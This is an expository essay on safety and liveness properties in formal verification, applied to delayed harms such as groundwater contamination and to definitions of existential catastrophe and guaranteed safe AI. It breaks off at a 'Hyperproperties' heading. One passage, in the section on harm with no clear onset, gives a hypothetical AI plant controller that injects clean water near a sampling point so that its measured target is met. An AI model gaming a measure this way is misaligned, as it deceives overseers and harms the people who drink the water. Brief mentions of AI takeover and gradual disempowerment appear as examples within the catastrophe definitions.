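# Safety, liveness and time limits in specifications of delayed harm

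## What are safety and liveness properties?

Safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of requirement in formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every train waiting at a red signal eventually gets a green one. One collision is enough to show that the safety requirement has failed, and nothing that happens later can undo the failure. Even a six-hour wait at a red signal doesn't show that the liveness requirement has failed, because the signal may still turn green.

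Computer scientists developed the distinction between safety and liveness properties for programs, and it is less clear how it applies to harms that appear years after the act that caused them. A spilled chemical may travel underground for a decade before it reaches anyone's drinking water, and by then nobody can undo the spill. Could any observation refute the claim that running a system will never cause a catastrophe, or could any proof establish it? What do we lose if we accept a promise that covers only the next five years?

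### Where the distinction comes from

In a concurrent program, several processes run at once and share data. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test, so Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, looked for a practical way to prove such programs correct. He held that a proof must cover two essentially different types of property. A safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety requirement is that the buffer always holds between 0 and b messages, so that the producer never writes into a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one.

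In 1967, Robert Floyd showed how to prove that a program with a single process never stops with a wrong answer, and that it does stop. Safety and liveness generalise these two properties. Lamport (2024) explains in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he needed something broader because few concurrent programs are supposed to stop. He now describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. He took the names from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they mean something else.

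The two kinds of property also require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. In 1977 the distinction relied on an informal understanding of "something". Lamport gave a formal definition of safety in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave one of liveness a year later.

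### A plant, a leak and a well

This section illustrates the definitions with an invented example in which an AI system runs a plant that makes industrial solvent. If a tank leaks, the solvent seeps through the ground and contaminates the town well 8 to 12 years later, unless somebody pumps it out within 3 years of the leak.

Suppose the leak happens in year 1, and pumping helps until year 4 but not afterwards. Year 4 is the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm, even if the harm is not yet visible. Contamination reaches the well some time between year 9 and year 13, so a chemist who tests the well every year will find clean water until at least year 9. The onset delay is the time from leak to contamination, here 8 to 12 years.

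Four letters describe what matters in a given year: r for a leak, k for pumping out the solvent, c for contamination of the well, and d for decommissioning the plant.

A state describes the situation at one moment. Here each year has one state, which records which of the four letters hold in that year. A trace is an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, and describes one complete course of events. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace, and is all that anyone can have observed by a given date. In one trace, year 0 is quiet, the tank leaks in year 1, nobody pumps, and contamination sets in from year 10. An observer at the end of year 6 has seen a prefix of seven states. The same prefix also begins a trace in which the contamination comes in year 12.

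A property is the set of traces that meet some requirement. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

Infinite traces are convenient even though nothing runs forever, just as arithmetic is easier with all the integers than with the integers up to some largest one. The usual way to extend the trace of a program that stops is to repeat its final state forever. This needs some care at the plant, because the groundwater keeps moving after decommissioning ends the production of solvent. The states after the closure therefore still have to record what happens in the well.

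### Writing requirements down

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a compact notation for properties. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). In the table, p and q stand for any conditions on a state.

| Formula | Reading | A trace satisfies it when |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds in every state |
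| F p | eventually p | p holds in at least one state |
| p U q | p until q | q holds in some state, and p holds in every state before that one |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q is true, or p holds forever |
| G[0,5] p | p throughout the window | p holds in every state from year 0 to year 5 |

Inside a larger formula, the count starts from the state under consideration instead of from year 0. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) takes "until" as basic and derives "eventually" and "always" from it. F p is "true until p", and G p means that ¬p never happens. The paper uses strong until, so "p until q" requires q to happen at some point. Weak until drops that requirement, and the difference will matter below.

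Operators can be nested. G (r → F k) means that somebody eventually pumps out every leak. Pumping thirty years after a leak would satisfy this formula but would be too late to help the town. The town needs G (r → F[0,3] k), which requires pumping within three years of each leak. The interval in square brackets is a time window, a stated period to which the requirement applies.

### The definitions of 1985

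Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned "something bad" and "something good" into mathematics. Write S^ω for the set of all traces and S* for the set of all finite sequences of states. Let σ be a trace and σ[..i] its first i states, and write σ ⊨ P when σ belongs to the property P. Then P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ S^ω: σ[..i]β ⊭ P.

This means that every trace that violates P has a prefix after which no continuation can satisfy P. Such a prefix is called a bad prefix. For example, G ¬r requires that the tank never leaks. A trace that violates it contains a first year with a leak. The prefix that ends with that year is a bad prefix, because every continuation of it still contains the leak.

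P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S^ω: αβ ⊨ P.

If P is a liveness property, every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P, so P has no bad prefix. F d is an example, because the owners could still decommission the plant next year however many years it has been running. The rule G (r → F k) is another, because a year of pumping with no leaks afterwards can follow any history of neglected leaks.

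The definitions put almost no limits on what counts as a "bad thing" or a "good thing". However, a bad thing must be discrete, meaning that if it happens, there is an identifiable point by which it has happened. This requirement does not apply to good things. For example, starvation freedom is a liveness property that requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so its good thing is an endless series of events.

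In these definitions, the continuation β can be any infinite sequence of states, even a physically impossible one. They allow a continuation in which a tonne of solvent vanishes from the ground overnight, as well as one in which it moves slowly toward the well.

Alpern and Schneider argue that their definition of liveness could not be any broader. If a proposed liveness property failed their test, there would be some finite sequence that no continuation could make satisfy the property. Reaching that sequence would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be at least partly a safety property. They also considered narrower definitions, including absolute liveness, which requires that any trace that satisfies the property still satisfies it after any finite history is added to the front. The pumping rule fails this test. A trace with no leaks and no pumping satisfies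 the rule, but if a year with a leak is added to the front, nobody ever pumps that leak out. "Every request eventually gets an answer" fails for the same reason, and because it is a typical liveness requirement, they rejected the narrower definition. They admit that no proof could show that their definitions are the right ones, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well defined.

Lamport (2025), *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, defines safety slightly differently from Alpern and Schneider. Lamport considers only properties that are unaffected by repeating a state, since recording the plant monthly instead of yearly should not change whether a property holds. A finite sequence satisfies a property if the infinite sequence made by repeating its last state forever does. A safety property is one that a trace satisfies exactly when all its nonempty prefixes do. The two definitions agree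 for properties unaffected by repetition. They disagree on some others, such as "the value of x differs in any two successive states", which Alpern and Schneider count as safety and Lamport's definition excludes.

### Every property splits in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. An example is "no contamination until decommissioning", (¬c) U d. Contamination in year 10 of a plant that is still running violates it permanently, so it is not a liveness property. A plant that runs forever with a clean well also violates it, because d never occurs, but no prefix of that trace is bad, so the requirement is not a safety property either.

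Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses the closure of a property P, written cl(P). A trace belongs to cl(P) if each of its finite prefixes is a prefix of some trace in P. This means cl(P) contains the traces for which no finite observation rules out P.

1. The closure contains P. If σ is in P, every prefix of σ begins a trace in P, namely σ.
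2. The closure is a safety property. Take a trace outside cl(P). It has a prefix α that begins no trace in P. Every other trace that starts with α has this same prefix, so it lies outside cl(P) too. Hence α is a bad prefix for cl(P).
3. The closure is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let Q be any safety property containing P, and take a trace outside Q. It has a prefix after which no continuation is in Q. None is in P then, so the trace lies outside cl(P) as well. Everything in cl(P) is therefore in Q.
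4. Now let L consist of P together with every trace outside cl(P). A trace in both cl(P) and L cannot be one of those outside cl(P), so it has to be in P. Conversely, every trace in P is in both. The intersection of cl(P) and L is exactly P.
5. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence α. If some trace in P begins with α, that trace is in L. If none does, every trace that begins with α lies outside cl(P), and so is in L. Either way α has a continuation in L.

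The closure rules out every violation that shows at some finite date, and L rules out the rest. L includes every trace that has already broken the safety part. Step 5 depends on including these traces, and doing so is harmless because cl(P) already excludes them.

The 1985 paper uses topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits, to give the argument for step 5, following a suggestion by Gordon Plotkin. Two traces are close if they agree for a long time. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two traces that agree on exactly their first n states as 2⁻ⁿ. For example, a plant that runs quietly forever and one that runs quietly until its decommissioning in year 10 agree on the ten states from year 0 to year 9, so their distance is 1/1024. If decommissioning comes in year 20, the distance is less than a millionth.

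A set of traces is closed if it contains every trace that its members come arbitrarily close to. F d is not closed. It contains the traces in which the plant is decommissioned in year 10, 20, 30 and so on, and these come arbitrarily close to the trace in which the plant runs forever, which F d does not contain. A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every trace, just as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number. F d is dense, since one can copy any trace for as long as one likes and then decommission the plant. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense ones. Alpern and Schneider regard the simplicity of this characterisation as a sign that their definitions capture something fundamental.

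Two safety properties taken together always make a safety property, but the same is not true of liveness properties. For example, "from some point on, the tank leaks every year" and "from some point on, the tank never leaks" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the set of all traces, which requires nothing.

Such decompositions should be read with caution, because whenever there are at least two different states, every property P is the intersection of two liveness properties. For two different states a and b, the first set contains P and every trace that ends in a repeated forever, and the second contains P and every trace that ends in b repeated forever. Both sets are dense, and only the traces in P belong to both. Even "the tank never leaks" can be written this way, so a requirement built only from liveness properties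 can still be violated by a single bad year. Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness for this sort of reason, because the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property.

### Decomposing a requirement on the plant

Take (¬c) U d again. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their own example of a mixed property, and their recipe gives

(¬c) U d = ((¬c) W d) ∧ F d.

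The safety part, (¬c) W d, forbids contamination before decommissioning but does not require decommissioning. Its bad prefixes are the histories in which the well is contaminated in some year and the plant has not been decommissioned by then. It is also the closure of the original property. The closure adds only the traces in which the plant runs forever and the well stays clean, and each prefix of such a trace could still be extended by decommissioning the plant before any contamination. The liveness part, F d, requires the plant to be decommissioned eventually.

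The proof constructs a slightly weaker liveness part than F d. The set L from step 4 leaves out only the traces that the closure added, so it is F d ∨ F c, meaning that eventually the owners decommission the plant or the well is contaminated. This is a strange "good thing" to require, since contamination would satisfy it. Combined with the safety part, however, it gives the same property as F d does, because (¬c) W d rules out contamination before decommissioning. The theorem uses the strongest possible safety part and the weakest possible liveness part, and an engineer will usually prefer something more natural.

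The split can also be done mechanically. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) uses Büchi automata, finite machines that read a trace one state at a time and accept it if they pass through a marked position infinitely often. A machine for (¬c) U d needs two positions. It starts in "waiting" and stays there as long as neither c nor d occurs. When d occurs, it moves to "closed", the marked position, and stays there. If c occurs first, it has no move and rejects the trace. Marking "waiting" as well gives the safety part. The machine now accepts a trace in which the plant runs forever with a clean well, but it still rejects one in which contamination comes before closure. Adding a third position, also marked, to the original machine gives the liveness part. The machine enters this position whenever it would otherwise have no move, and never leaves it. It then rejects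 a trace only if it stays in "waiting" forever, so the liveness part is again F d ∨ F c.

The formula (¬c) U d places no condition on what happens after decommissioning, so it permits later contamination. Suppose the tank leaks in year 1, the owners close the plant in year 5 and the solvent reaches the well in year 10. This trace satisfies the formula because the plant closed before the solvent reached the well.

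Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem again from the opposite direction. They start from definitive prefixes, which settle whether a trace satisfies a property P, however the trace continues. A prefix is good for P if every continuation of it satisfies P, and the bad prefixes of P are the good prefixes of its complement. The kernel of P is the set of all traces that have a good prefix for P. The rest of P has no good prefixes of its own, because such a prefix would also be good for P, and every trace beginning with it would already be in the kernel. So every property is a union of two parts, where some finite observation confirms each member of the first part and none confirms any member of the second. Applying this to the complement of P and replacing "confirm" with "refute" gives the theorem of 1985. They checked all their definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant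 that accepts an argument only if each step follows by the rules of logic.

### Guaranteed safe AI

One research programme for AI systems includes requirements like those on the plant. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing cannot give enough confidence in a highly capable system, because testers may fail to find the dangerous case. They propose that developers supply a quantitative guarantee with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

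A verifier needs a world model because the harm occurs outside the machine. Without one, it can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs, for example by proving that the AI never opens the drain valve while the tank is full. Whether the town ends up drinking solvent depends on soil, rock and rainfall, and somebody has to model these before anyone can prove anything about the town's water. Under the definition, the model must also cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. For the plant, the model therefore has to extend to the well and cover at least the time the solvent takes to get there.

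In the formal version, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set is useful when experts cannot agree on a single distribution. For example, if a hydrologist is sure that the delay is between 8 and 12 years but has no idea which year is most likely, the model can include every distribution over that range. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets its specification. A weaker guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

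Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that by "safety" they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their form, and not the strict sense from Alpern and Schneider used above. A "safety specification" for the plant could therefore be G ¬c, but it could also be F d, which is pure liveness, or a limit on the probability of contamination, which is not a set of traces. One has to look at the content of a "safety specification" to determine whether a finite record could ever show a violation.

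### Why a useful plant needs liveness

Suppose the AI system at the plant keeps every valve shut from the first day and never makes any solvent. The empty tanks don't leak and the well stays clean, but the system is useless. Lamport writes, "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties". His standard example is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never execute a critical section of code at the same time. The critical section might, for instance, control a shared printer. In *Session 9 Liveness*, a lesson from his online tutorial, Lamport points out that an algorithm trivially meets this requirement if it never lets any process use the printer.

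Doing nothing can still violate some safety properties, because a deadline can turn a demand for action into a safety property. Suppose the tank was already leaking when the AI system took over. The rule G (r → F[0,3] k) is a safety property because three years without pumping after a leak make a bad prefix, and an idle plant violates it. Lamport makes the same observation about a program that has to finish within a billion years, because a finite record is enough to show that it did not. Idleness can never violate a safety property that only forbids the system to act.

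To rule out the idle plant, the specification needs a usefulness requirement, such as "every order for solvent eventually leads to a delivery". This is a liveness property with the same form as the rule that somebody eventually pumps out every leak. It sets no deadline, so a delivery in the year 3000 would satisfy it but help nobody. Lamport accepts this objection in theory but thinks it matters little in practice. Proving that something happens eventually is often much easier than proving that it happens by Friday. Finding that a plant never delivers also shows that it won't deliver by Friday.

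Liveness properties can also expose mistakes in a model, and this use matters more when the main concern is harm. Some mistakes in translating a system into mathematics make safety properties easier to prove. Suppose a sign error in the plant's world model means that liquid never leaves a tank. A verifier would then easily prove G ¬c, and the proof would be correct relative to the model. It would be worthless as a guarantee for the town, but nothing in the proof would reveal the error. An attempt to prove that orders lead to deliveries would fail at once, because no solvent in the model ever reaches a customer.

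## Is "no catastrophe ever happens" a safety property?

"No catastrophe ever happens" is a safety property if a catastrophe is an event with a date, such as solvent reaching the town well, however late it comes. If a catastrophe is instead a loss from which nobody ever recovers, the claim is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it. Philosophers who write about existential catastrophes, meaning those that would end humanity or ruin its future, usually have both kinds in mind.

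### Events with a date

The formula G ¬c requires the well to be clean in every year. Like G ¬r, it is a safety property, and its bad prefix ends with the first contaminated year. If the tank leaks in year 1 and contamination sets in from year 10, the bad prefix has 11 states. If the solvent needed 10,000 years to seep through the rock, the bad prefix would have about 10,000 states. A delay makes the bad prefix longer but cannot make it infinite, because any harm that occurs does so after a finite number of years.

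A clean record of any length cannot establish G ¬c, because contamination could still occur after the record ends. Any contamination violates the formula, even if the AI system did not cause it.

Human extinction also happens at a definite time. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. If x means that no humans are alive in a given year, then G ¬x is a safety property, although no human could observe its violation. They treat the loss of the ability to reproduce as a different event, because inferring extinction from it requires biological and technological assumptions. A prefix that ends with an infertile but living population is therefore not yet a bad prefix for G ¬x.

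However, the requirement G ¬x is impossible to meet. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Only premature extinction is a catastrophe. She adds that *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species need not be a catastrophe, so x should stand for the end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

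"Premature" needs a benchmark, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) uses technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. With m for maturity, the requirement becomes (¬x) W m, "no extinction before maturity". This is a safety property whose bad prefixes are the histories in which humanity dies out without having reached maturity.

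### Losses without recovery

Suppose the town could tolerate a contaminated well for a while, and the catastrophe would be the well staying contaminated forever. The requirement is then G (c → F ¬c), meaning that every contamination eventually ends. Equivalently, the well is clean in infinitely many years.

Like the rule that somebody eventually pumps out every leak, this is a liveness property. It has no bad prefix, because the water could become clean and stay clean after any finite history, even a thousand years of contamination. A trace violates the property if contamination starts at some point and never ends. After 500 years, almost all of them contaminated, an observer of such a trace still can't rule out that the well will be clean in year 501. A clean continuation may be physically absurd, and the property can have a bad prefix under a world model that excludes it.

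The same reasoning applies to G (collapse → F recovery), the claim that civilisation recovers from every collapse. Greaves describes the problem informally. If a totalitarian regime used AI to take over the world, an observer soon afterwards might well call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain that the takeover was permanent. Under the 1985 definitions, waiting longer doesn't help, because a later observer has also seen only a finite prefix.

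A specification should therefore list extinction separately from collapse. If it covers extinction only as a collapse without recovery, extinction no longer has a bad prefix, because the definitions allow a continuation in which people reappear. In the conjunction ((¬x) W m) ∧ G (collapse → F recovery), premature extinction violates the first part at a definite date, while an endless collapse violates only the second.

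### Definitions of existential catastrophe

For Bostrom, a risk is existential if it could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out too early, or could bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop well. He divides such risks into four classes, and each class has a formula that rules it out.

| Bostrom's class | What happens | Formula that rules it out | Kind |
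|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | (¬x) W m | safety |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | F m | liveness |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | G (flawed → F remedied) | liveness |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently | G (ruined → F restored) | liveness |

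The formulas for extinction and stagnation combine to give (¬x) U m, which has the same form as "no contamination until decommissioning". Extinction violates the safety part of this formula, and stagnation violates the liveness part. Of the four classes, only extinction has a bad prefix. The definitions of the other three depend on the words "never", "irremediably" and "permanently".

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia that keeps civilisation intact but has little or no value. The last two are "unrecoverable", which is stronger than "unrecovered". A trace records whether civilisation recovers, but not whether it could have.

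Whether a trace satisfies G (collapse → F recovery) depends on whether recovery happens, but whether a collapse destroys humanity's potential depends on how likely recovery is. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord counts a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe even if "some remote chance of recovery" remains. Suppose civilisation collapses, the odds of recovery are tiny, and it recovers anyway after 10,000 years. That trace satisfies the formula, although most of humanity's potential was gone at the time of the collapse. Another trace, in which recovery is likely in every century but by bad luck never happens, violates the formula although the potential was never gone.

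Other definitions also refer to what is possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) loosely counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it makes the futures realistically open to civilisation far less valuable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "strict" loss of control for harm from which no action at any future point would enable society to recover. Neither defines a property in the 1985 sense, because whether a trace belongs to a set depends only on what happens in that trace, not on what could have happened instead. Stating such a requirement requires a branching-time logic, which can express that some continuation from each reachable state leads to recovery, and a world model to determine which continuations count as possible.

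Greaves distinguishes *ex post* definitions, based on the value that humanity's future actually loses, from *ex ante* definitions, based on the loss of expected value. She suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that the best understanding of "potential" makes its loss equivalent to a loss of expected value. An *ex ante* definition makes the catastrophe easier to date. The *ex post* loss may depend on the whole of the future, but expected value, given a set of probabilities, can drop sharply in a particular year, so "no such drop ever happens" is a safety property.

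### Harm that stops for good

The rule that every contamination eventually ends permits a well that is contaminated every second year forever. To forbid this, one can require that the well is always clean from some year on, written FG ¬c. Bostrom's varieties of stagnation include recurrent collapse, a never-ending cycle in which civilisation collapses and recovers. This cycle satisfies G (collapse → F recovery) but violates FG ¬collapse. A collapse with no recovery violates both formulas.

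FG ¬c is again a liveness property, because any finite history can be followed by clean water forever. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) places the two formulas in a finer classification. "Every contamination eventually ends" is a response property, the same type as "every request eventually gets a grant". "Contamination eventually stops for good" is a persistence property, a countable union of safety properties, in this case "the well is clean from year 0 on", "the well is clean from year 1 on", and so on. Each of these has bad prefixes, but the union has none, because the clean period could still start after any contaminated year. If the town names a year, say year 30, a single contaminated year after that refutes the claim.

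FG ¬c is a weak way to rule out catastrophe because it permits any finite period of harm, including a century of poisoned water. If c is badly chosen, a catastrophe can even make the formula true. Suppose c means that somebody in the town is drinking contaminated water. If the water kills everyone, c is false from then on and the trace satisfies FG ¬c. Extinction likewise ends all harm to living people, so a requirement that harm eventually stops needs a separate requirement that people survive.

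### Amounts of harm

Some catastrophes are a matter of how much damage occurs. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extended the 1985 distinction from yes-or-no requirements to quantities. A quantitative property is a function Φ that assigns a value to every trace, such as the total amount of solvent released or the longest delay between a leak and the pumping. One can then put forward a hypothesis about the value, for instance that it is at least v. The property Φ is safe if some finite prefix refutes every wrong hypothesis of this form. When the values are real numbers, this means that for every trace σ and every v

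Φ(σ) < v ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: sup{Φ(σ[..i]β) : β ∈ S^ω} < v.

Here "sup" is the least upper bound of the values still possible after the prefix. Φ is co-safe if the corresponding condition holds for hypotheses that the value is at most v.

The names "safety" and "co-safety" follow the convention that high values are good. High damage is bad, and a cap on damage is a hypothesis of the form "at most v", so the relevant condition for a cap is co-safety. Boker and colleagues prove that for values on a single scale, such as real numbers, Φ is co-safe exactly when every cap Φ ≤ v is a safety property in the 1985 sense.

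Henzinger and colleagues explain the idea with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that tracks which values are still possible after each observation. Their examples concern the time between a request and the grant that answers it. At the plant, the leak is the request and the pumping is the grant. Suppose the tank leaks in year 1 and nobody has pumped by the end of year 5. The longest delay is now at least 5 years, so the ghost monitor has ruled out every smaller value, which refutes a cap of 3 years. The monitor can never rule out any value for the long-run average delay, because future leaks can outweigh any finite history.

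Now let dᵢ ≥ 0 be the litres of solvent that the plant releases into the ground in year i. A cap on the total requires

d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … ≤ B.

The running total never falls. If the infinite sum exceeds B, the running total exceeds B in some year, and the history up to that year is a bad prefix. The cap is therefore a safety property, but small changes to its wording can alter this:

- **A strict limit.** Suppose the total must stay below 100 litres, and the plant releases 50 litres, then 25, then 12.5 and so on. The infinite total is exactly 100, which violates the requirement. But after any finite number of years the total is below 100, and it would stay there if the releases stopped.
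- **Credit for clean-up.** If the owners may subtract solvent that they pump out later, and the rules put no limit on this credit, they can offset any past release. The cap on the net total then has no bad prefix.
- **No stated number.** The requirement that the total be finite is a liveness property, because the releases could always stop next year. If the plant releases only whole litres, it is the same as requiring that releases eventually stop for good.

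A cap on the long-run average, the limit of (d₀ + … + dₙ₋₁)/n as n grows, is also a liveness property. Suppose the plant releases 1,000 litres a year for 50 years and then nothing. The average is 50 litres after a thousand years, 0.05 litres after a million, and tends to 0. If the plant instead releases nothing for 50 years and 1,000 litres in every later year, the average tends to 1,000. The first 50 years don't affect the limit, and neither does any other finite period, so a finite record can neither refute nor confirm the cap. A single disaster of any finite size also adds nothing to the long-run average, which makes it a poor measure of catastrophes.

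Discounting makes both refutation and confirmation possible. Suppose each year's damage counts 5% less than the same damage a year earlier. A litre released in year 10 then counts as about 0.6 litres, and a litre released in year 100 as about 0.006. If the plant can release at most 1,000 litres a year, everything from year 100 on adds at most 118 discounted litres, and everything from year 200 on adds less than one. Boker and colleagues show that, for values on a suitable numerical scale, the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe. The record becomes informative because late harms count for almost nothing, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to prevent them.

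Henzinger and colleagues prove that the 1985 decomposition also carries over, so every quantitative property is the minimum, on each trace, of a safe property and a live one. For example, let the value of a trace be the long-run share of years with clean water, or 0 if the residents ever abandon the town. The safe part is 1 if the residents never abandon the town and 0 if they do. The live part is the long-run share of clean years, whether or not they abandon it. The safe part therefore captures an event that happens at a particular time, as extinction does, and the live part captures the quality of the long-run future.

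Boker and colleagues also give algorithms that classify a quantity described by a finite automaton with numbers on its transitions. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) describes a software tool that runs such checks. The checks work even for long-run averages, although no algorithm can decide in general whether two automata of that type assign the same value to every trace. An engineer who writes a damage score in this form can use a program to check whether finite records can refute claims about it.

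### Harm with no clear onset

So far c has been either true or false in each year. Suppose instead that the solvent arrives gradually, with 1 microgram per litre in year 9, 2 in year 10, and so on. No single year is clearly the one when the water became contaminated. The town can give contamination a date by setting a threshold. If c means "more than 5 micrograms per litre", it becomes true in year 14. If it means "more than 10", it becomes true in year 19. G ¬c is a safety property with either threshold, and logic gives no reason to prefer one, so the town has to choose by weighing health, cost and how much risk it will accept.

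The definitions of existential catastrophe contain similar choices. Bostrom's "drastic" destruction of potential needs a threshold, and Ord says he leaves his thresholds vague. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual case, permanent human disempowerment. People could hand more and more decisions to AI systems and come to depend on them until humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future, without any acute disaster. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A threshold such as "no institution is able to replace the systems within a year" would settle when the loss begins. But the definition also requires the loss to be permanent, and no threshold on the amount of influence can settle whether it is.

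Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree in edge cases about whether somebody has been harmed. They note that one can often find a proxy that is easier to define and measure. The danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. At the plant, an AI system trained to keep the sampled water below 5 micrograms might inject clean water next to the sampling point. The formula would then hold every year even though the town was drinking water contaminated with solvent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when a single one is hard to get right. For the plant, this could mean checking several thresholds at several places.

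### The rule against unbounded evaluations

Dalrymple and colleagues also write that safety specifications "cannot include unbounded evaluations of the world-state". This rule limits the size of a score, not the length of time, so it does not exclude requirements over unlimited time such as G ¬c. They explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, to relieve "optimisation pressure". This requires the level of satisfaction to have an upper bound, at least in theory.

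Suppose a system is scored on how many litres of clean water the plant delivers in the next five years, with no maximum score. Although the period is short, the system can always do better by taking over another spring or pipeline. G ¬c covers unlimited time, but it is either satisfied or not, and a system that keeps the well clean satisfies it and cannot do better. The rule therefore permits G ¬c and excludes the five-year score. It also permits a cap on total damage, because a trace either stays within the cap or does not. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, as a suitable specification language, and PCTL can express requirements without a time limit.

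### Three senses of "checkable"

A claim about the future can be checked in three senses. It is refutable if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. It is confirmable if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which no continuation can violate it. It is provable on a world model if one can show that every trace the model allows satisfies it.

| Requirement | Refutable | Confirmable | Typical proof on a model |
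|---|---|---|---|
| The well is never contaminated, G ¬c | yes | no | an invariant |
| The owners eventually decommission the plant, F d | no | yes | a quantity that keeps falling |
| Every contamination eventually ends, G (c → F ¬c) | no | no | a quantity that keeps falling |
| Contamination eventually stops for good, FG ¬c | no | no | a falling quantity, then an invariant |
| Total damage is at most B | yes | no | an invariant on the damage so far |
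| Long-run average damage is at most a | no | no | a bound on every cycle that the model can repeat |
| Discounted damage is at most B | yes | yes, unless it equals B exactly | a bound on the discounted sum |

We refute or confirm a claim by observing the one course of events that actually happens, whereas a proof covers every course of events in the model. A claim can therefore be provable even if no observation could ever refute or confirm it. Suppose the tank has stopped leaking, and in the model the solvent in the ground then decreases by at least one litre every year until none is left. This proves that the contamination ends, because the solvent eventually runs out whatever the starting amount.

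If the real rock traps some of the solvent forever, the conclusion may be false, but no finite record will contradict it. The proof assumes that the solvent decreases by at least one litre every year until none is left. That assumption, however, is a safety property, so a single year of measurements without such a decrease refutes it.

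## What changes when the catastrophe must result from the system?

Even natural contamination violates G ¬c. The promise that no catastrophe ever *results* from the plant is narrower, because it covers only catastrophes that the plant causes. Checking it requires comparing two traces, one of what happened and one of what would have happened without the plant.

Suppose the rock near the town contains arsenic, which will reach the well in year 20 whatever the plant does. The tank leaks in year 1, and the solvent reaches the well in year 10. Let c mean that the well is contaminated with either substance. Let t be the actual trace, and let u be the trace without the plant but with the same rock and rainfall. Contamination begins in year 10 of t and in year 20 of u. Whether the contamination "results" from the plant depends on how one writes the requirement.

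One version is a no-earlier rule: contamination comes no earlier than it would have without the plant. Formally, for every year i,

c holds in t[i] ⇒ c holds in u[j] for some j ≤ i.

Two finite prefixes refute this rule. The well is contaminated in year 10 of t but clean throughout years 0 to 10 of u, and no continuation of either prefix can change that.

A more lenient sooner-or-later rule lets the plant contaminate only a well that would eventually have become contaminated anyway. If t satisfies F c, then u must satisfy F c too. The arsenic in year 20 is enough to satisfy this rule. Without the arsenic, the plant violates the rule, because the well would otherwise have stayed clean for ever. But no pair of finite prefixes can show this violation, because even after a thousand clean years in u, some other pollutant could still arrive.

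The sooner-or-later rule is also far too weak. Everybody who drinks from the well will die eventually, so by the same reasoning no poisoning ever causes a death. Likewise, humanity will die out at some point, as Greaves notes, so extinction occurs in every counterfactual trace and no AI system could violate the rule. A causal claim about extinction therefore needs a date or a margin. "The plant does not bring contamination forward by more than five years" has a margin, and finite prefixes of 11 states of t and 16 clean states of u can refute it.

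### Hyperproperties

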